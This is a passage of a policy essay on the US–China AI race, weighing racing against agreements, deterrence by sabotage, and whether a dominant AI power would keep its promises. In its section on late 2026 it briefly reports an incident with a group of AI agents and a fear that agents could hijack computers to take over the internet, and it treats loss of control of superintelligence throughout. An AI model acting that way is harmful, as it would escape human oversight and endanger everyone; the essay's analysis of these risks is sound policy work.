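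The main disagreement is probably over whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule, as a commenter on Tegmark's essay points out. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny might accept a considerable risk of losing control to prevent it. Tegmark thinks that risk is far too high. He expects the race to end in an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother, whichever country wins.

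### Tool AI under national standards

Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He thinks tool AI would provide nearly everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, safer cars and better teaching. Today's military AI also qualifies, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

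Each country would set legally binding safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Low-risk tools would face few or no rules, while developers of dangerous tools would have to show that those tools were safe. Tegmark wants quantitative guarantees for AGI. He notes that regulators accept a jet engine only if its failure rate is below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and a nuclear reactor only if its risk of meltdown is below 0.0001 per cent per year. Companies could not deploy AGI until they met a comparable standard. The rules would also cover the development of the most dangerous systems, as existing rules do for research that could start a pandemic.

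Tegmark expects each government to adopt standards out of self-interest, so governments would not need to trust each other at first. Self-interest works well for drugs, since an unsafe drug mostly harms people in the country that approves it. It works less well for AGI, because a government that doubted the danger might set a lax standard in the hope of gaining an advantage, and other countries would share the consequences if that government was wrong. The strategy therefore depends on the main governments roughly sharing Tegmark's view of control. Controllable tools could also help someone build an uncontrollable system, so the standards would have to restrict what the tools can do for AI researchers.

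The plan would still involve some dominance. Tegmark expects the United States and China, once both have adopted standards, to start "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same. Smaller countries would still have to follow rules made by others, but two powers would enforce them instead of one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that a race is self-defeating, but they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They start from the assumptions of those who want to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

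If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the project could destroy the value of its nuclear deterrent. It might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the Americans finish. It would have to attack early, since a finished superintelligence could defeat it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger:

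- China might not realise what is at stake. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably give the project away.
- China might believe that it could still win. But this requires a very close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

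If Chinese spies can steal American research, China keeps up and the lead disappears. Security good enough to stop them would give China a stronger reason to use force.

If AI could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To gain a decisive advantage over rivals with advanced AI of their own, the system would have to improve so quickly that they could not keep pace, which would leave little time to develop and test methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain much the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

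The argument works best against Aschenbrenner, who shares its assumptions. It is weaker against someone who only wants to keep up with China, and Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The prediction of war also depends on Beijing taking superintelligence seriously well before it exists, which the Chinese delegation of 2024 did not appear to do. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader, but this is fairly weak evidence because the players risked no real losses.

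They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Their illustration gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (The paper's table prints these last two numbers the other way round, which contradicts its own definition.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back too when

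10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

By Katzke and Futerman's scoring, a state should comply with an agreement even if it thinks its rival is only 12 per cent likely to comply. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support one. But the required likelihood is this low only because they score mutual restraint as ten times as good as a race.

They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI, because it would need the largest data centres. This has become less convincing as companies build enormous data centres for commercial use. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would probably need access to the buildings or the chips, and states might refuse it for fear of revealing other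 secrets.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would interfere with each other's AI projects, and that the threat of interference could prevent a race. They reason that a state would fear a rival approaching superintelligence because the rival might lose control of it or use it as a weapon. Either would threaten the state's survival, so it would disable the project before either could happen. If every major power knows this, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

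Rivals' responses could range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable result would be the death of everyone. Only two months earlier, Schmidt's own think tank had recommended several government AGI programmes.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to act on its own estimate of how close a rival is to superintelligence. The government may start a conflict over a commercial product by acting too early, or act too late to stop the rival. Satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing, and a small group of researchers could make a decisive improvement in algorithms without any new construction.

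Escalation is another problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This warning conflicts with the plans for a national project, because Aschenbrenner and Gladstone's Harris brothers want the government involved largely to protect the laboratories from foreign agents. If the government succeeded, China could no longer rely on cyberattack and sabotage, which are less likely than missile strikes to start a war.

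A Chinese threat to bomb American data centres would also be hard to believe. If nuclear weapons deter the United States from coercing China, they should also deter China from firing missiles at sites in the United States. China would probably risk an attack only if it thought its own deterrent was about to become useless. Cyberattacks and sabotage are more plausible, though they might only delay a project. Taiwan's chip factories are more vulnerable than sites in the United States, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

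MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a deterrent. States have good reasons to interfere with a rival that seems close to dominance, so it is unsafe to assume that they will not stop the leader. It is much less certain that the threat of interference would deter both sides from seeking dominance.

### Would a large lead buy time for safety?

Advocates of a lead agree with critics that a close race is dangerous, and conclude that the United States should widen its lead. A leader 12 months ahead could take the six-month halt Aschenbrenner suggests and still be in front. On this view, export controls and better security are safety measures because they give the leader more time.

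Some people who don't build AI models also favor extending the American lead over China. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, both to gain time to manage risks and to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. They are not sure that slowing down AI would do more good than harm. They also recommend work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later.

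The arithmetic is right, but a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it chooses to use it for that purpose. An American company could be a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of its nearest American competitor, and it would still be under pressure to hurry. Aschenbrenner would remove that pressure by merging the companies, and Amodei now wants them to agree on limits. Both proposals imply that a national lead is not enough by itself.

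A larger American lead would reduce the pressure on US companies to rush, but it may also frighten China and give it more reason to interfere. A pause for testing, however, might need a lead of only six months or a year, much less than the United States would need to threaten China's survival. A moderate lead could therefore bring most of the safety benefit without provoking an attack, provided that Beijing could tell how large the lead was and believed it would stay moderate, which is harder to believe when Americans talk of an "eternal 1991".

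Tegmark would add that extra months are useless if nobody knows how to solve the problem. Amodei used to have a similar doubt about slowing down. He thinks researchers could have learned little from a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour. He now considers the models a "gold mine of insight" and believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

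### How much risk would make racing a mistake?

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state might rationally risk everyone's survival. In it, the United States believes that its superintelligence project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control, but that holding back would leave a 20 per cent chance of China building superintelligence. It considers that outcome as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead. The example leaves out the possibility of an agreement that would lower the 20 per cent chance.

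A slightly fuller calculation includes one. Give a safe win a score of 1, a safe outcome that both sides share 0.5, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −2. Suppose that a country has an 80 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, and that even an agreement carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If r is the risk of catastrophe in a race, the expected scores are:

Racing: 0.8 × (1 − r) − 2r = 0.8 − 2.8r

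Agreement: 0.5 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.375

Racing is better only if 0.8 − 2.8r is more than 0.375, which means that r must be below about 15 per cent.

The threshold depends on how close the race is. It rises to about 19 per cent for a country with a 95 per cent chance of winning and falls to 5 per cent for a country with an even chance, which should therefore race only if racing is no more dangerous than the agreement. A close race is thus a bad choice, because each side has less to gain and is under more pressure to neglect safety. The weaker country in the original example, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, should prefer the agreement however safe the race is.

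The threshold also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. A score of −2 is mild for an event that might kill everyone. With a score of −10, the threshold falls from 15 to about 8 per cent.

Doubts about compliance push the threshold up. Let q be the chance that the rival secretly breaks the agreement and builds advanced AI alone, so that the country that complied loses even if no catastrophe occurs. If cheating is as dangerous as an open race, the agreement is worth

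0.375 × (1 − q) − 2qr

If the side that cheats is still as careful as the agreement requires, the risk stays at 5 per cent and the agreement is worth more. The table shows how low the risk from racing must be for racing to be the better choice.

| Chance that the rival cheats | If cheating is as dangerous as a race | If cheating carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 18% | 17% |
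| 20% | 21% | 19% |
| 30% | 24% | 20% |
| 50% | 34% | 24% |

Moderate distrust of the rival therefore changes the choice between racing and an agreement only for someone whose estimate of the risk is near the threshold. Someone who puts the risk from a race at 40 per cent should prefer the agreement even if the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should race even if the rival is certain to comply.

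Under the same scores, a country would be tempted to cheat if r is below about 21 per cent, because building advanced AI alone while its rival complied would score 1 − 3r, which is then more than 0.375. Between 15 and 21 per cent, both countries prefer an agreement to a race but would gain by breaking it, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need good inspections. Above 21 per cent, neither gains by cheating if the other complies, and they are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Whether their optimism about verification is justified therefore depends on r, a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

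### The turn of late 2026

Amodei moved partway towards his critics' position in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

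His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

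One of those levels is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the Cold War SALT agreements. SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, but nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement from outside. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a discouraging precedent, because it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

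Amodei still supports the controls on chips and distillation that Anthropic requested in May, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He is therefore asking the United States both to slow down and to protect or widen its lead. These aims are compatible if the lead gives the United States time to slow down, but the restrictions may make China less willing to take part in the third of his three steps.

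The New Indian Express summarises a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. That outcome disappears when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when it has fewer chips. If this is right, showing Beijing evidence of AI accidents might do more to encourage restraint than another round of export controls. The result depends on the model's assumptions, though, and a country with very few chips might be unable to sprint whatever it believed.

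The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. American negotiators had met much the same suspicion in 2024.

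The two governments were nevertheless already talking about AI. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the White House in late September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the first round of what the US government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue in November.

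Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. An obvious candidate is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

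Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the details come from Bessent, who mentioned no way of checking compliance. The Chinese state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted both countries to keep AI under human control.

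On the day of the meeting, a new American export rule took effect. It requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and is meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in foreign data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Washington is in effect combining talks with tighter controls, as Amodei proposes, but without the slowdown he also wants.

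In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, Amodei called a halt or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Tegmark would instead forbid companies to build AGI until they had shown that they could control it.

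The Shenzhen meeting produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government has announced a limit on how capable its companies' models may be. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

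## What would make a dominant power benevolent

The fourth premise in the case for dominance is that the leader will use its position well. Advocates usually defend it by saying that the leader would be a democracy. But voters in a democracy choose a government to look after them, not foreigners, and a president who means well leaves office after at most eight years. A dominant power would have to pass four tests to count as benevolent:

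- Good aims: it intends to benefit the people it dominates as well as its own.
- Lasting limits: something would restrain it if its aims changed.
- Credible promises: other countries have good reason to expect the benefits it has offered them.
- Consent: the people who live under its terms have accepted them and have some way to change them.

A state can pass some of these tests and fail others. A colonial government that built hospitals might have had good aims, but it ruled without consent. Every candidate for dominance claims good aims, and other countries can hardly check them, so they have to judge mostly by limits, promises and consent.

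### Hegemonic stability theory

Some scholars of international relations have argued that a dominant state is good for everyone. The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the classic version in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain was no longer able to lead the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Hegemonic stability theory generalises this into the claim that the international system is most stable when a single state leads it.

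The argument depends on public goods, which *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* defines as goods that one country can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Safe sea lanes are a standard example. Small countries benefit whether or not they pay, so most don't, and only a very large state gains enough to pay for nearly everything itself. In this version, the hegemon is benevolent in effect, even if it acts out of self-interest.

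In Robert Gilpin's harsher version of hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon usually emerges from a great war and sets rules that suit itself, providing public goods partly to make its rule acceptable. Eventually the costs of its position outgrow the benefits, and a rising power challenges it. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one and points out that both assume the issues at stake are public goods.

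Most of what a leader in AI could offer is not a public good. A company can cut off a customer's access to a model, and a chip in one data centre is unavailable to another. The benefits the entente offers work as an incentive only because the coalition can withhold them. Preventing an engineered pandemic is much closer to a public good, since it protects every country. The theory therefore gives more support to a hegemon that prevents catastrophes than to one that rewards its supporters.

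John Ikenberry is more hopeful that a hegemon might accept limits. He argues that a state that has just won a war knows its lead will fade, so it has a reason to create institutions that will protect its interests when it is weaker. Other states join because the institutions reduce what the strongest member can gain from its strength and give them some assurance that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Once governments have built their policies around these institutions, replacing them is difficult. Ikenberry's main example is the order that the United States built after 1945, including NATO and the International Monetary Fund. He also thinks that democratic hegemons are better than others at binding themselves.

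Critics dispute this on several grounds. Robert Keohane argued that states can cooperate without a hegemon if they deal with each other repeatedly and can monitor compliance, and Duncan Snidal thought that smaller states often gain enough from cooperation to share its costs. John Mearsheimer and other realists expect a hegemon to undermine its own institutions when they stop serving it. Dominic Tierney argues that great powers build international order because they face a rival, so the Soviet threat may explain American generosity after 1945 better than American dominance does.

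Ikenberry's argument also depends on the leader expecting to decline. If Washington expected its lead in AI to shrink, it would have good reason to accept rules that would later protect it. It would have much less reason if it expected the "runaway advantage" Amodei describes, because it would never need the protection. A coalition that hoped for an "eternal 1991" would need some other reason to limit itself.

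### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It was a democracy with a weapon that seemed decisive, and it had made promises about how it would share and use that weapon.

The earliest promise was to Britain. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model, gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second document at Hyde Park, which provided for full cooperation after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology its own scientists had helped develop. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the wartime agreements. In January 1948 Britain also gave up its right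 to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

This could happen without any American leader being malicious. Roosevelt made a secret promise and died, and Congress, which had never heard of the promise, passed a law for its own reasons. Britain could do little except build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. It tested thermonuclear weapons in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to resume close nuclear cooperation. Britain got back much of what Roosevelt had promised only after showing that it could build the weapons without American help.

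The United States made a more ambitious offer to the Soviet Union. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would control the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

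Moscow saw the American proposal for international control of the bomb as a plan to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme first, while the Americans kept their bombs until they were satisfied. Even after destroying them, the Americans would know how to build more. The body enforcing the rules would also have had a pro-American majority. The Soviet counter-proposal called for a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any serious inspection, which Washington found equally unacceptable. Stalin had already started a crash programme, so perhaps no terms would have stopped him. But even a Soviet leader who sincerely wanted international control would have had reason to reject an American promise he could not enforce.

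Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting an international authority with sole control of major weapons, and should threaten war if it refused. He thought Moscow would probably give way but was prepared for war if it did not, as he confirmed in a 1959 BBC interview. His aim was good, since he wanted to prevent a nuclear war that he thought would otherwise become almost inevitable, but his plan fails the test of consent completely. His forecast has also been wrong so far, because the two powers faced each other with nuclear weapons for four decades without using them. Russell's confidence in that forecast is a reason for caution about current claims that a brief window justifies coercion.

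The best evidence that a dominant power can be benevolent is that Truman's government did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because American restraint may have owed as much to practical limits as to good intentions. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first, its public wanted the troops home, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

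The United States made its most generous nuclear offer after its monopoly had ended. Atoms for Peace, which Amodei cites as a precedent for sharing the benefits of AI, began in December 1953. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device a few months earlier, and both powers were competing for the loyalty of other countries. The program gave recipients reactors and training, but it also brought some of them closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-designed reactor that used American heavy water. This offer and the restored cooperation with Britain both suggest that the United States shared more when it had less power to refuse.

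AI differs from the bomb in ways that change these lessons. AI could speed up AI research and widen the leader's advantage, whereas an atomic bomb did not help its owner design the next one, and the American lead lasted only four years. Model weights are also much easier to copy than a large uranium plant, so a dominant power that gives them away cannot take them back, a danger O'Keefe saw in his own scheme. Finally, a government can use AI against its own citizens, for which the bomb was of little use, so limits on government power at home matter far more than they did in 1946.

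### The commitment problem

Britain in 1946 faced a commitment problem, which arises when a state would like others to trust its promise but will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Suppose that keeping a promise costs the leader s, that other countries can impose a cost of c if it breaks the promise, and that the leader attaches a value of m to keeping its word for its own sake. It keeps the promise only if

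c + m > s

Suppose the leader would lose 10 by providing the benefits it promised, and allies could make it lose 12 by refusing to supply chipmaking machines. The leader then has a reason to keep its promise even if it has no goodwill. If AI later helps it make the machines at home, the loss allies could impose might fall to 2, and the leader would keep its promise only if it valued its word at more than 8. Decisive superiority pushes that loss towards zero by definition, because other countries cannot seriously punish a state that can defeat all of them combined.

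From then on, whether the promise is kept depends on m, which changes with every government. If each administration has a 90 per cent chance of caring enough to keep it, the chance that five in a row will do so is about 59 per cent.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if an intelligence explosion is fast, long and concentrated in one place, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models or giving the weights to other political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice". Forethought recommends giving excluded countries large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, so that they don't steal weights, neglect safety or attack data centres. These reassurances would be least credible if one project were about to become a world government,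 which is also when excluded countries would need them most.

Generosity might still survive if it required giving up very little. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a slightly generous person who owns 1,000 galaxies. Giving away 0.1 per cent of them would give everyone now alive about ten solar systems. In the formula, s becomes so small that almost any goodwill is enough. This works for medicines and income but not for power, because one country cannot gain influence over world affairs without others losing some. Bostrom also accepts that the distant prospect of such abundance may not reassure governments much in the years before superintelligence.

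A leading power that wants others to trust its promises has to bind itself while they can still punish it. It can ensure that breaking its promises would still harm its interests later, or that it cannot act without its partners.

### Amodei's limits on democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports arming democracies with AI but compares them to an immune system that could turn on the body it protects. He ranks democracies that compete in AI as the second most worrying potential abusers, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of autocracies that merely host data centres. He says democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

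Amodei treats two uses of AI, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, as entirely illegitimate. He thinks two others, fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI, can legitimately help defend democracies, so he asks for caution and close oversight instead of a ban. He worries most about having too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people might control an army of drones, whereas a general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs many others to cooperate. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to supervise such weapons directly.

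Amodei argues that existing American law may not prevent mass surveillance with AI. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but it would probably allow the government to record public conversations on a large scale. Nobody could have listened to so many recordings in the past, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to close this gap. He then wants democracies to build on their own rules to create an international taboo against using AI for repression, the worst forms of which might count as crimes against humanity.

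These limits are more specific than anything in Aschenbrenner's plan, and the street-corner example shows that Amodei has thought about how a government could abuse AI without breaking the law. But they mostly protect citizens of the dominant country. The two firm bans cover surveillance and propaganda at home, and Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The bans would protect a Brazilian or an Indonesian living under the dominant country's terms much less than an American, unless the international taboo also bound the country that promoted it.

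The rule gives less guidance in harder cases. Nearly everyone can agree that watching all citizens would make a democracy resemble an autocracy, but it is less clear whether patrolling a border with a drone swarm would. Amodei also wants democracies to acquire the tools before the new safeguards are enacted, so for a time the public would depend on existing law, officials' restraint and whatever limits a developer can write into its contracts.

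### Would the limits survive democratic backsliding?

Amodei concedes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. It found 45 countries moving towards autocracy. It is therefore unwise to assume that a country will remain a democracy for as long as it remains dominant, although these figures do not show that any particular member of the coalition will stop being one.

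If a democracy had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming an autocracy, its chance of becoming one within 30 years would be about 26 per cent. This favours sharing control among several countries. If nine members each faced that 26 per cent risk independently, the chance that at least five would become autocracies would be about 6 per cent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that members would insist on checks because each fears the others. The true chance would be higher than 6 per cent because democratic backsliding tends to spread between countries. A majority of members also offers little protection if one member holds most of the votes.

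Statutes are weak protection against a government with a majority in Congress, because that majority can repeal them. A constitutional amendment would last longer, but it needs the support of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. It is hard to imagine a ban on surveillance winning that much support unless an abuse had already shocked the country, and by then the government might have the tools to prevent the amendment.

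*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a polemic in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, rejects the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that a government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten other countries, and that aggression abroad is the better test. By that test, it argues, the United States has the far worse record. Its examples include the wars after 2001, the capture of Venezuela's president and American threats to take Greenland by force.

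The distinction is a good one, because good government at home is only indirect evidence of good aims abroad, and Greenland belongs to Denmark, a democratic ally. The magazine's conclusion that China is more trustworthy goes too far. For most of the period it discusses, China had much less power to act far from its borders, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do with decisive superiority. The same evidence better supports a warning about anyone with that much power.

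Current Affairs also objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms for defence, its rival takes this as preparation for attack and arms in response, and both end up less safe. Amodei makes the dilemma worse by considering the stronger position that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read this would have reason to doubt any promise that the coalition would respect China's sovereignty.

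### What excluded states want

China's proposals emphasise equal standing among countries. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups and ideological divisions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing hoped to host in Shanghai. Developing countries would get help building their own AI, and the United Nations would have a central role.

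China's proposals promise equality among countries, so on paper they do better on consent than any American-led plan. They also suit China's interest in gaining foreign customers and ending chip controls. They offer nothing comparable to Amodei's proposed ban on domestic surveillance, because they call for respecting every political system, including those that repress their citizens. If China gained decisive superiority, its promises of equality would face the same commitment problem as American promises.

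Most middle powers worry about depending on either side. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers, the giant American cloud companies. A few middle powers have leverage. Forethought suggests that the countries essential to making chips could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, supply China instead, or close their markets to American AI. It advises them to form a bloc before negotiating with Washington. Some could also start a joint project, an "Airbus for AGI". Britain used a similar strategy after 1946, but it took more than a decade.

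Most developing countries have no such leverage. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) complains that they appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits that a coalition might choose to give. Yet many of them have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, so an engineered disease or a large cyberattack would hurt them badly. Ryan argues that a closed coalition cannot verify compliance, because some of the dangerous work will take place outside it, and cannot be legitimate, because the countries that must comply had no part in writing the rules. He points out that the nuclear age produced inspections and a treaty designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants a UN process on verifying frontier AI, and eventually a body that is broader than any one coalition and has the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

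Ryan is right that a coalition cannot inspect a laboratory in a country that has no reason to let it in. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, though, since the nonproliferation treaty recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many countries accepted this unequal arrangement because they also did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. Ryan himself acknowledges that negotiators spent a decade on a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and that the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early.

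Forethought defends leaving most countries without much formal power. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a reasonable argument about the danger of autocracy, but it concerns the variety of views inside the project and gives the billions of people outside it no reason to accept the project's decisions.

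### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that the United States can share control of a strategic technology and later accept a smaller share. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Washington could have built the system alone but invited allies in 1964 because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and the rules ensured that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, exactly the share that Canada, Australia and Japan held together, so Europe could delay those decisions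 but not block them.

In return for these favourable terms, the Americans promised to negotiate permanent ones later, and they did. The agreement that took effect in 1973 capped their vote at 40 per cent and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

However, Intelsat was never tested by a member with decisive superiority. The American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, so Washington was trading away influence that it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is growing. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive advantage.

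Its 2026 design is meant to fill that gap. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their part in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could win ordinary decisions alone. Decisions about the values built into the AI, the release of weights and the deployment of models would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block such a decision.

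Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI and a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would also reserve 10 per cent of its equity for them, half divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. Countries that continued training frontier models would be shut out of AI-related trade.

To guard against an American seizure, the leaders of all the founding countries could use switches to disable the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, who could decrypt them only if two-thirds agreed.

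The timing of the permanent agreement is a weakness. The draft treaty lets members wait until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought wants the delay because people will understand the problem better by then and have AI to advise them. But if AGI produces decisive superiority within a year or two, members would be negotiating when the strongest of them could already ignore the result. The design would then depend almost entirely on the switches and the encryption.

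### Open Global Investment

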